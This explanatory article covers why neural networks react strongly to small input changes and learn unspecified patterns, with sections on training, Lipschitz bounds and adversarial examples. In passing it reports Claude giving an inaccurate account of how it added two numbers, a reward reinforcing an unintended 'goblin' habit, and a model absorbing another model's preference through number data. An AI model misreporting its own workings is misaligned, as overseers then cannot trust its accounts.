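# Why small input changes can shift a neural network's behaviour, and how it learns patterns nobody specified

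## What developers specify in a neural network and what training adds

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by working through examples. Developers can run and test the finished network, but they never wrote down how it works, and its behaviour sometimes surprises them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered photographs so slightly that a person can hardly see the change. AlexNet, an image classifier, had labelled the originals correctly but labelled the altered versions "ostrich". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, further trained a language model only on three-digit numbers generated by another model that had been instructed to love wolves. With its standard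 opening instructions in place, the trained model named the wolf in as many as 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before this training.

Cases like these raise the questions of why a small change to a network's input can have a large effect on its output and where patterns that no developer specified come from. The answers overlap because the patterns a network learns help determine which small changes have large effects.

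### A function built from layers

The smallest part of a network is the neuron, which is itself a simple function. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write it as

$$\nu(x) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b).$$

A neuron multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$, the activation function. "Weights" usually includes the biases too, since training adjusts both.

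A neuron with two inputs might have weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. A common activation function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.4, the sum falls to −0.1 and the output is zero, and any further rise has no effect. This bend in the response makes stacking neurons worthwhile, because without it a chain of weighted sums of any length would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

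A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The lists of numbers that pass between layers are the network's hidden states. They carry features, which are properties of the input that the network computes and can use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers in an image model might pick up edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. Training produces the edge detector without a programmer coding it.

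The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there are two classes, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%.

Language models process text in the same way, except that software first cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the network and that training adjusts along with the other weights. The layers turn the embeddings into hidden states, one for each position in the text. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a mechanism called attention lets the hidden state at one position draw on those at other positions.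 The final layer gives each token in the vocabulary a logit as a candidate for the next token. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the network receives tokens rather than the text itself, even an extra space can change its input.

### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers and language models the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Over $m$ examples, with inputs $x_i$ and right answers $y_i$, the quantity to minimise is the average

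$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{loss}\big(\Phi(x_i, w),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the network and $w$ stands for all its weights.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. It computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved a little, and then moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Backpropagation makes this feasible by computing all the derivatives in one backward pass through the layers. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

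Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights. The loss of a deep network has many dips and flat stretches where it may settle. Networks also tend to have more weights than training examples, as Petersen and Zech note, so many different settings of the weights can fit the same data about equally well.

Developers train language models in stages. During pre-training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the token that actually comes next is the right answer. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as sample conversations. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and is rewarded according to a scoring rule or human judgement.

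### Few choices, many weights

Developers choose the architecture, the training data, the objective (the loss or reward) and training settings such as the learning rate. Training determines the weights and the patterns they encode.

Even in a tiny network, training sets far more numbers than developers specify. One network that Szegedy and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ten outputs. Those four sizes give it 78,500 weights and biases in the first layer, 10,100 in the second and 1,010 in the last. Training set all 89,610. The network misread 1.64% of digits it had not seen before, and its designers could report that figure without being able to say what any particular weight was for.

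*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI in unusual detail, and the data, code and intermediate versions of the weights are all public. The team chose two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. It then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text they could handle, and fine-tuned them in several further stages. The team also removed duplicate text, set the proportions of the sources and repeated material that scored as higher quality.

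Developers choose the pre-training text in bulk. A person reading five tokens a second without a pause would need some 37,000 years to get through it, so nobody inspected it the way an editor inspects a book. When developers decide to use a source, they include all of its patterns, even ones they have never thought about.

The code, data and settings that developers choose may largely determine how accurate a network is, while having much less control over which answers it gives. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares fifty pre-training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the weights and how the training text is grouped into batches. Accuracy was much the same from seed to seed, except in two unstable runs, but individual answers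 varied more. On easy science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

These models are small by current standards, and the figure may not apply to large ones. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models become alike again more quickly late in training, while the smaller ones they studied never do. They also found that models trained from different seeds reach similar predictions sooner and more reliably for frequent words, and for function words such as articles and prepositions, than for rare words and content words. This would make sense if the data strongly constrain what models learn about common patterns but leave rare ones partly to chance differences between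 runs.

### Any feature that lowers the loss

A classifier that separates dogs from cats could rely on the shape of the ears or on a faint texture that no person has ever used to tell the animals apart, and the loss contains no term that favours the ears. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) consider a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, such as how furry an image is, and rescale it to have mean zero and unit variance. A feature is useful if it correlates positively with the label, meaning that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero, and the higher the average, the more useful the feature.

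Suppose the classifier adds up its features, each with its own weight $w_f$, and answers according to the sign of the total. The simplest loss for it is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\cdot\big(b + \textstyle\sum_f w_f f(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. The derivative of this loss with respect to $w_f$ is $-\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, so each step of gradient descent raises $w_f$ in proportion to the feature's correlation with the label. Nothing else about the feature enters the calculation. If furriness and the faint texture both have a correlation of 0.3, both weights rise by the same amount, and whether a person would endorse the texture as a reason makes no difference.

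This loss is simplified. Real losses level off as the classifier becomes confident, and in a deep network training has to build the features as well as weight them, so it also matters how easily gradient descent can learn a feature. Neither difference adds a check on whether the feature makes sense to people.

Developers can bring in their own judgement by changing the data or the objective, for example by using rewards based on human preferences. But a reward can also reinforce patterns that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later noticed that the word clustered in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2%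 of the datasets it audited, that reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

The habit spread beyond the conditions in which the developers had rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer between conditions, which later training on the model's own outputs could have reinforced. It reports no comparison run without the reward, so the evidence for this causal explanation is correlational, though it fits the explanation well.

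### Three senses of "hidden"

A learned pattern is a regularity that the trained weights encode, whether or not any developer intended it. The term is broader than "feature" and covers the link between a texture and a label, the grammar of English, a method of adding numbers and a tendency to mention goblins. People often call such patterns hidden, which can mean different things. A pattern may be unspecified, meaning that no developer wrote it down or asked for it. It may be unnoticed, meaning that the developers do not know the network has it. Or it may be hard to read from the weights, so that someone who can see every weight still cannot tell whether the pattern is there or how it works.

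A behaviour can be unspecified in one of these senses but not in the others. Developers want a language model to write grammatical English and can easily see that it does, but they cannot look up the rules in the weights. Nobody specified the goblin habit, and for a while nobody noticed it. It became obvious once staff began to count words, and they traced it by comparing outputs and rewards, without having to decipher the weights.

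Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. Nobody had given Claude an algorithm for addition. The researchers found that it runs two computations in parallel, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly, and combines them to reach 95. Claude's answers show that it can add, but its method is hard to identify from them. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude wrongly describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

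A neural network's weights are hard to interpret even when they are public. Each output depends on many alternating weighted sums and non-linear steps, and a single neuron often means little by itself. Szegedy and colleagues picked out the images that most strongly activated one neuron, then the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons, and found that both sets looked equally coherent. They judged this by eye, but it is evidence against being able to understand a network one neuron at a time. Newer tools do better, but in March 2025 Anthropic said that its method took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words and captured only a fraction of the computation.

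Researchers therefore learn much of what they know about a network by changing its input and watching the output. Such tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues found their altered photographs, which they named adversarial examples, by computing which change of pixels would most increase the network's error. They observed that random changes of the same size would rarely have produced such examples.

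## How sensitivity to small changes is defined and measured

A network is sensitive at an input if a small change to that input produces a large change in the output. Researchers measure this sensitivity by dividing the size of the output change by the size of the input change. The input is a list of numbers, such as pixel values or embeddings, and so is the output, such as logits or hidden states. The size of a change $\delta$ is usually its Euclidean length, written $\|\delta\|$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

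### Non-linear does not mean sensitive

A response is linear if halving the change halves the effect, and if two changes made together have the sum of their separate effects. Any other response is non-linear. The ReLU, for example, is non-linear because it bends at zero.

A function can be sensitive to small input changes without being non-linear, and vice versa. The function $f(x) = 1000x$ is linear, and it turns a change of 0.001 into a change of 1. The function $g(x) = 0.001\sin x$ is non-linear, but no change of input, however large, moves its output by more than 0.002. A ReLU's outputs for two inputs are never further apart than the inputs, so any amplification in a ReLU network comes from its weights. In fact, one well-known explanation of adversarial examples is that networks are too linear.

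Because a neural network is non-linear, its sensitivity varies from input to input. The network may be nearly flat around one photograph and steep around another, whereas a linear function is equally steep everywhere. Describing a network's sensitivity therefore requires both a local measure and a global one.

### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

For a function with one input and one output, the local measure is the slope. A network has many of each, so it has a table of slopes, the Jacobian $J(x)$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. For a small enough change $\delta$,

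$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta,$$

so at close range the network behaves like a linear function. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the directional derivative $J(x)v$ gives the rate at which the output moves as the input moves along $v$, and its length $\|J(x)v\|$ is the stretch in that direction. The largest stretch over all directions is the norm of the Jacobian, $\|J(x)\|$, which equals its largest singular value.

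Suppose a function has two inputs and two outputs, with

$$J(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

From the same starting point, a step of 0.01 in the first input moves the output by 0.03, and a step of 0.01 in the second moves it by 0.001. The function is thirty times as sensitive to the first input as to the second there.

Text is discrete, so for language models the derivatives are taken with respect to the token embeddings, which can vary continuously. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the Jacobian $J_t$ of a late hidden state with respect to the embedding of one token $t$ in the prompt. For a chosen direction $v$ in the output, the length of $v^{\mathsf T}J_t$ is the largest factor by which a tiny change to that token's embedding can move the output along $v$. This length serves as a score for how much each token influences a prediction.

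The global measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$. As Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, set out, $L$ equals the largest value that $\|J(x)\|$ takes at any input. It is a worst case twice over, because it picks the steepest place and then the steepest direction there.

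### How stretching compounds

A deep network can be very sensitive even if no single layer is. If each of 20 layers stretches a difference by a factor of 1.5, the total stretch can reach $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300.

A network stretches a difference between inputs by the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants only if each layer passes the difference on in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 1.5 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, so the product allows a stretch of 2.25. But together the layers multiply both inputs by 0.75, so they shrink every difference.

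In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) analyse a function for which the compounding is exact. The hat function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the input reaches 1. Its slope is 2 on the way up and −2 on the way down, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute it. Each further copy that the output is fed through doubles the steepness. After 20 copies the slope is about a million, so a step of a millionth can carry the output from 0 to 1. Despite this extreme local sensitivity, the output always stays between 0 and 1, so inputs that start far apart cannot end up much further apart.

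### Why multiplied bounds are too high

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, point out that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. Researchers compute bounds instead, and the simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' own Lipschitz constants. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a bound for each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000, so the change in the output can be at most about 793,000 times the change in the input.

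The chain rule shows what this product leaves out. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_0, \dots, W_\ell$, the Jacobian is

$$J(x) = W_\ell\, D_\ell(x)\, W_{\ell-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_0.$$

Each $D_r(x)$ has a 1 for every neuron that is active at input $x$ and a 0 for every neuron that is not. The product $\|W_\ell\| \cdots \|W_0\|$ is computed as if every neuron were active and every layer received a difference in the direction to which it is most sensitive.

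Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the product of layer bounds with the sensitivity they measured on photographs. For the five convolutional layers of a separately trained AlexNet, the product was 2,510, but the largest local Lipschitz constant (in effect, the norm of the Jacobian) at 500 photographs was 1.44. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the distance between outputs was at most 0.00732 times the distance between the photographs. For GoogleNet, a deeper image classifier, the product was $9.67 \times 10^{12}$ and the largest ratio for a pair was 0.0484.

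The gap between 1.44 and 0.00732 has a different cause from the gap between 2,510 and 1.44. When Zou and colleagues moved away from a photograph in its most sensitive direction, the stretch matched the Jacobian's prediction only for very small steps and fell as the steps grew. Two different photographs are much too far apart to show the predicted stretch.

Replacing the ReLUs with functions that leave their input unchanged raised the largest ratio among the compared pairs from 0.00732 to 0.0908 in AlexNet, and from 0.0484 to 1,100 in GoogleNet. The altered networks are not realistic classifiers, because they were never trained to work without ReLUs. Still, the result runs against the idea that a network's sensitivity comes from its non-linearity, since the ReLUs reduced the stretching here.

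The largest Jacobian norm found by sampling inputs is only a lower bound on $L$, because an untested input may have a larger one. Khromov and Singh measured the gap on a problem with only two input variables, where they could cover the whole range with a million points. The training data gave a lower bound of 135.8, the dense search gave 144.2, and multiplying the layers' bounds gave an upper bound of 389.1. For ResNet50, a much larger image classifier, the lower and upper bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. A dense search is impossible there, but in the related ResNet18 the researchers blended the images with the highest Jacobian norms to look for larger norms between them, and the norms less than doubled. The true maximum for inputs resembling real images is therefore probably near the lower bound.

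Much of this steepness appears during training. In one small network that Khromov and Singh tracked, the largest Jacobian norm on the training data grew 63-fold from random initialization to the end of training.

In transformers, attention multiplies hidden states by one another, so the effect of changing one can grow with the size of the others. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that self-attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the size of its inputs is limited. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) altered the architecture and restricted the weights so that the Lipschitz constant would have a bound. With a bound below 10, a language model with 145 million weights predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching that accuracy raised the bound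 to $10^{264}$.

A bound of that size is almost useless for predicting how the model behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the model with the bound of $10^{264}$ was 160, compared with 148,480 inside the ordinary one. Bounds for single components can be much more accurate. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that when the input to the softmax, which attention also uses, changes, the output changes by at most half as much. It reports measured values of 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3. For this component at least, the bound is accurate, and the overestimate comes from multiplying bounds together.

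### Thresholds and the margin

A classifier's logits usually vary smoothly with its input, but its answer changes abruptly because it is the class with the highest logit. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2.10 and 2.00, so the answer is "cat". If a small perturbation lowers the first by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, they become 2.04 and 2.06, and the answer changes to "dog". With only these two classes, the probability of "cat" falls only from 52.5% to 49.5%. A language model that always picks its highest-scoring token can change its choice just as abruptly at every token.

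Whether a shift changes the answer therefore depends on the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. In the example, the margin was 0.10. If it had been 5, the same shift would not have changed the answer.

The margin and the Lipschitz constant together give a guarantee. A perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ moves the list of logits by at most $L\varepsilon$. The gap between two logits changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and then it changes by $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the move. No perturbation of that size can change the answer if

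$$\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon < \text{margin}.$$

Abuduweili and Liu state this condition and a second version for perturbations measured by their largest entry. In the second version, the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, and $L$ must be defined with the same measure.

With $L = 1$ and a margin of 5, no perturbation shorter than about 3.5 can change the answer. With the bound of 793,000 for AlexNet, the same margin guarantees this only for perturbations shorter than about 0.0000045. That is far less than the smallest possible change to one pixel of a stored image, so the guarantee is valid but useless. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

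A low Lipschitz constant is not enough to show that a classifier is robust. Dividing all the logits by ten divides both $L$ and every margin by ten, and the classifier gives the same answers as before. A fair comparison needs networks that perform about equally well. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers with about 45% accuracy on unaltered images and Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. As adversarial perturbations grew, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy. It started out less confident in the correct class, but its confidence fell slowly, while the other network's dropped sharply. The two networks also differed in their training algorithm, so the bound may not account for the whole difference.

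### Worst case and average case

Someone defending a classifier against attack needs to know how it responds to the most damaging perturbation. For camera noise or typing errors, the typical response is more relevant, and the two responses can differ enormously.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer for each input, then averages these lengths over the inputs. This measure takes the worst case over directions but the average over inputs. The paper also defines a separate measure for random noise, for comparison.

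According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), if the boundary between two answers is nearly flat around an input with $d$ numbers, the random noise needed to change the answer is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the factor is about 388. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the result to other kinds of noise.

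Szegedy and colleagues found that a network can be much more sensitive to perturbations computed to cause errors than to random noise. They tested a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Computed perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misread every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images, so testing with random noise alone would have made the network seem very robust.

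### One pass and many steps

All the measures so far describe one pass through the network, from input to logits. A language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so a difference can also grow from one pass to the next. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) separately track a difference "vertically" through the layers of a single pass and "horizontally" from one generated token to the next at a fixed layer.

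The number of layers limits how many times a difference can be amplified within a pass, but a long answer may take thousands of passes. As long as two runs with slightly different inputs choose the same tokens, they add identical text. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, a small difference can make one run choose a different token, and all its later passes then start from different text. A model can therefore have modest sensitivity in each pass and still produce two very different answers. The Lyapunov exponent, from chaos theory, is the standard measure of how fast a difference grows over repeated steps.

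### What counts as small

All of these numbers depend on how one measures the change to the input, and reasonable measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. For the colour image with 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, brightening every number by 0.01 is a change of Euclidean length 3.9, and the largest change to any one number is 0.01. Switching a single number from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1, and the largest change is also 1. The brightening is therefore about four times larger by Euclidean length but a hundred times smaller by largest change. Neither measure matches what people notice, since sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change on both even though the photograph looks the same.

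The size of a change is harder to measure in text. A common measure is edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another, but it does not reliably track changes in meaning. Turning "The drug is safe for children" into "The drug is not safe for children" takes four insertions, counting the space, and reverses the meaning. Rewriting it as "Children can take this medicine without danger" takes many more edits and roughly preserves the meaning. Jaca and colleagues perturb embeddings instead, because they can control the size of the change exactly. They observe, however, that there is no canonical distance between embeddings, so they use several measures to check that their results do not depend on one. A perturbed embedding may also correspond to no real word.

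Some small changes should have a large effect. A model that gives the same advice with and without the word "not" in a prompt is not sensitive enough, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of zero would give every input the same output. The definition of an adversarial example therefore requires that the correct answer has not changed, which cannot be checked by measuring the distance between inputs. Szegedy and colleagues could assume that the correct answer stayed the same for their photographs, because a change too faint to see does not normally turn one object into another. With text, even a one-word edit can change the correct answer, so somebody has to judge whether it did.

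## Explanations of adversarial examples from linearity and high-dimensional geometry

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested the common assumption that a good image classifier gives the same answer for a photograph and for any image very close to it. For an image $x$ with $d$ values between 0 and 1, they chose a wrong class $l$ and looked for the shortest perturbation $\delta$ that would make the network $\Phi$ answer $l$:

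$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x+\delta)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the loss for class $l$, adjusting the weighting until the network classified the image as $l$. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes.

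"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported adversarial examples for every image tested, in every network, including small digit classifiers, AlexNet, and a network with about a billion weights that had learned from YouTube images without labels. For AlexNet, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a stored image. By contrast, one digit classifier still had 51% accuracy when random noise made the handwritten digits almost unreadable to people.

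### The puzzle of transfer

The researchers also tested the altered images on networks other than the ones they were made to fool. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 neurons caused a 20.3% error rate in the network with two layers of 100, where larger random noise had caused no errors. When altered images also fool a separately trained network, they are said to transfer.

The two networks had learned from the same digits, so they might have picked up the same chance patterns in that dataset. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations computed for the first network raised the second one's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%. But when they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. Perturbations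 of that size computed for the second network gave the first an error rate of 27%.

They suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, test images might almost never fall into a pocket, even though each has one nearby. The analogy shows how a network can be highly accurate and still have adversarial examples, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such pockets or why two networks would have them in the same places.

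### Many small pushes in one direction

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that does not require adversarial examples to lie in isolated pockets of input space. It starts from the limited precision of digital images. If a camera stores each pixel value in steps of 1/255, a classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than one step.

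A linear classifier can change its answer anyway. Its score for an image is the weighted sum $w\cdot x$, and a perturbation $\delta$ adds $w\cdot\delta$ to it. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight and lowering every value with a negative one, so that $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. All the contributions then have the same sign. With $d$ inputs and an average weight size of $a$, the score rises by

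$$w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,a\,d.$$

The largest change to any one value is still $\varepsilon$, but the change in the score grows with the number of inputs.

For example, a perturbation might move each of the 150,528 values in a colour image by 1/255, in a model whose weights have an average size of 0.01. If every move has the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by $150{,}528\times0.01/255\approx5.9$. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel. A sum of $d$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt d$, here 388, so with weights of equal size the score shifts by about $388\times0.01/255\approx0.015$.

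Suppose the score is the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog", and it starts at 4.6, which gives "cat" a probability of 99%. A perturbation aligned against "cat" lowers the score to −1.3 and the probability to 21%. The random perturbation leaves the probability within about 0.02 percentage points of 99%. Both change every value by the same amount, so they have the same Euclidean length. Random noise is mostly harmless because it almost never lines up with the weights.

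The remaining premise is that deep networks behave almost linearly near a typical input. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose components such as ReLUs partly because near-linear behaviour makes networks easier to train. If the premise holds, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image can take the place of the weights of a linear classifier, which gives the perturbation

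$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(\Phi(x,w),y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backward pass, where the search of 2013 needed many.

With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the method made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten test digits. A maxout network, whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional version, which applies the same small sets of weights across the whole image, misclassified 87.15% of small colour photographs at $\varepsilon=0.1$. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but the researchers defend it by pointing out that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them. A change of 0.007 per value was enough to make GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph.

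### Evidence for the linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the ten class scores of a maxout network as they increased $\varepsilon$ for one digit. The scores plotted as visibly straight segments, and the network kept misclassifying the digit over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, moving a little further in the same direction should often have restored the correct answer. The direction of the perturbation therefore seems to matter more than the exact point it reaches.

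The account also fits the results of training on different kinds of altered digits. A maxout network trained on digits with random noise of size 0.25 still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise. A larger maxout network trained on adversarial digits misread 17.9% of them. By the arithmetic above, random noise hardly changes the score, so training on it does little to change the weights that make the network vulnerable to aligned perturbations.

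Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A perturbation raises another network's loss if it points even partly along that network's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so their gradients point partly in the same direction. To test this, they gave the adversarial digits of a maxout network to two simpler models, a linear model and a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to stored points. When the linear model and the maxout network both misread a digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference supports a shared linear component, though the researchers accept that this component does not account for every mistake that transfers.

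### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument should compare the shift $\varepsilon a d$ with the score $w\cdot x$. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, both grow with the number of inputs and their ratio stays constant.

Enlarging images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 multiplied the number of inputs by 51 but did not make linear classifiers easier to fool. The classifiers for the two sizes had the same error rate, 2.7%, and a perturbation of about 0.16 per pixel made each misread 99% of the digits. If each pixel became 51 identical copies, weights 1/51 as large would give the same scores. The product $\varepsilon a d$ of the perturbation per pixel, the average weight size and the number of pixels would therefore stay the same.

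The result of the worked example therefore depends as much on the assumption that the weights average 0.01 as on the number of inputs. The objection doesn't change the fact that an aligned perturbation has about $\sqrt d$ times the effect of a random one, whatever the size of the weights. The experiment is also limited because enlarging an image by interpolation adds pixels with almost no new information, whereas a sharper photograph may contain faint new patterns that a classifier can use.

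A second example from Tanay and Griffin shows that linearity and many inputs are not enough to produce adversarial examples. In their two artificial classes, the left half of each 100-by-100 image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. The most efficient way to change its answer is to turn the black half grey and then white, which would also change a person's answer, so the classifier has no adversarial examples despite its 10,000 inputs.

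Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. In a simplified picture, the data is a flat sheet and the classifier's boundary is a second sheet that cuts across it. If the boundary stands upright, a point far from the cut is also far from the boundary. If the boundary leans over until it almost lies along the data, it still cuts the data along the same line and separates the classes equally well, but every point now has the boundary just above or below it. A computed push points straight at the boundary, which a random push rarely does.

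Tilting a linear classifier's boundary can bring it much closer to the data while barely changing the classifier's answers. Suppose the data vary a thousand times as much along one direction as along another, with normal distributions in both. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the narrow direction changes the answer for only 0.2% of the data, so accuracy on a test set would hardly change. But the distance from a typical point to the boundary shrinks by a factor of about 6.3, because it is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

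Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers link strong tilting to overfitting, which regularisation, a penalty on large weights, could reduce. But overfitting is a poor explanation of transfer. Two networks that overfit separate halves of a dataset should tilt towards different chance patterns, so perturbations made for one should not work on the other. Tilting could still explain transfer if the narrow directions contain real information about the classes, because using them would then help both networks classify correctly.

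### How linear networks are along the way

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As its input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method for locating every such switch exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to the line from an image to a gradient-sign perturbation of that image, to check whether the two lie on the same linear piece.

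The lines crossed many pieces, and usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the image datasets, they crossed a median of 1.36 times as many, with the middle half of the cases between 0.99 and 1.76. Along the lines, the gradient also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

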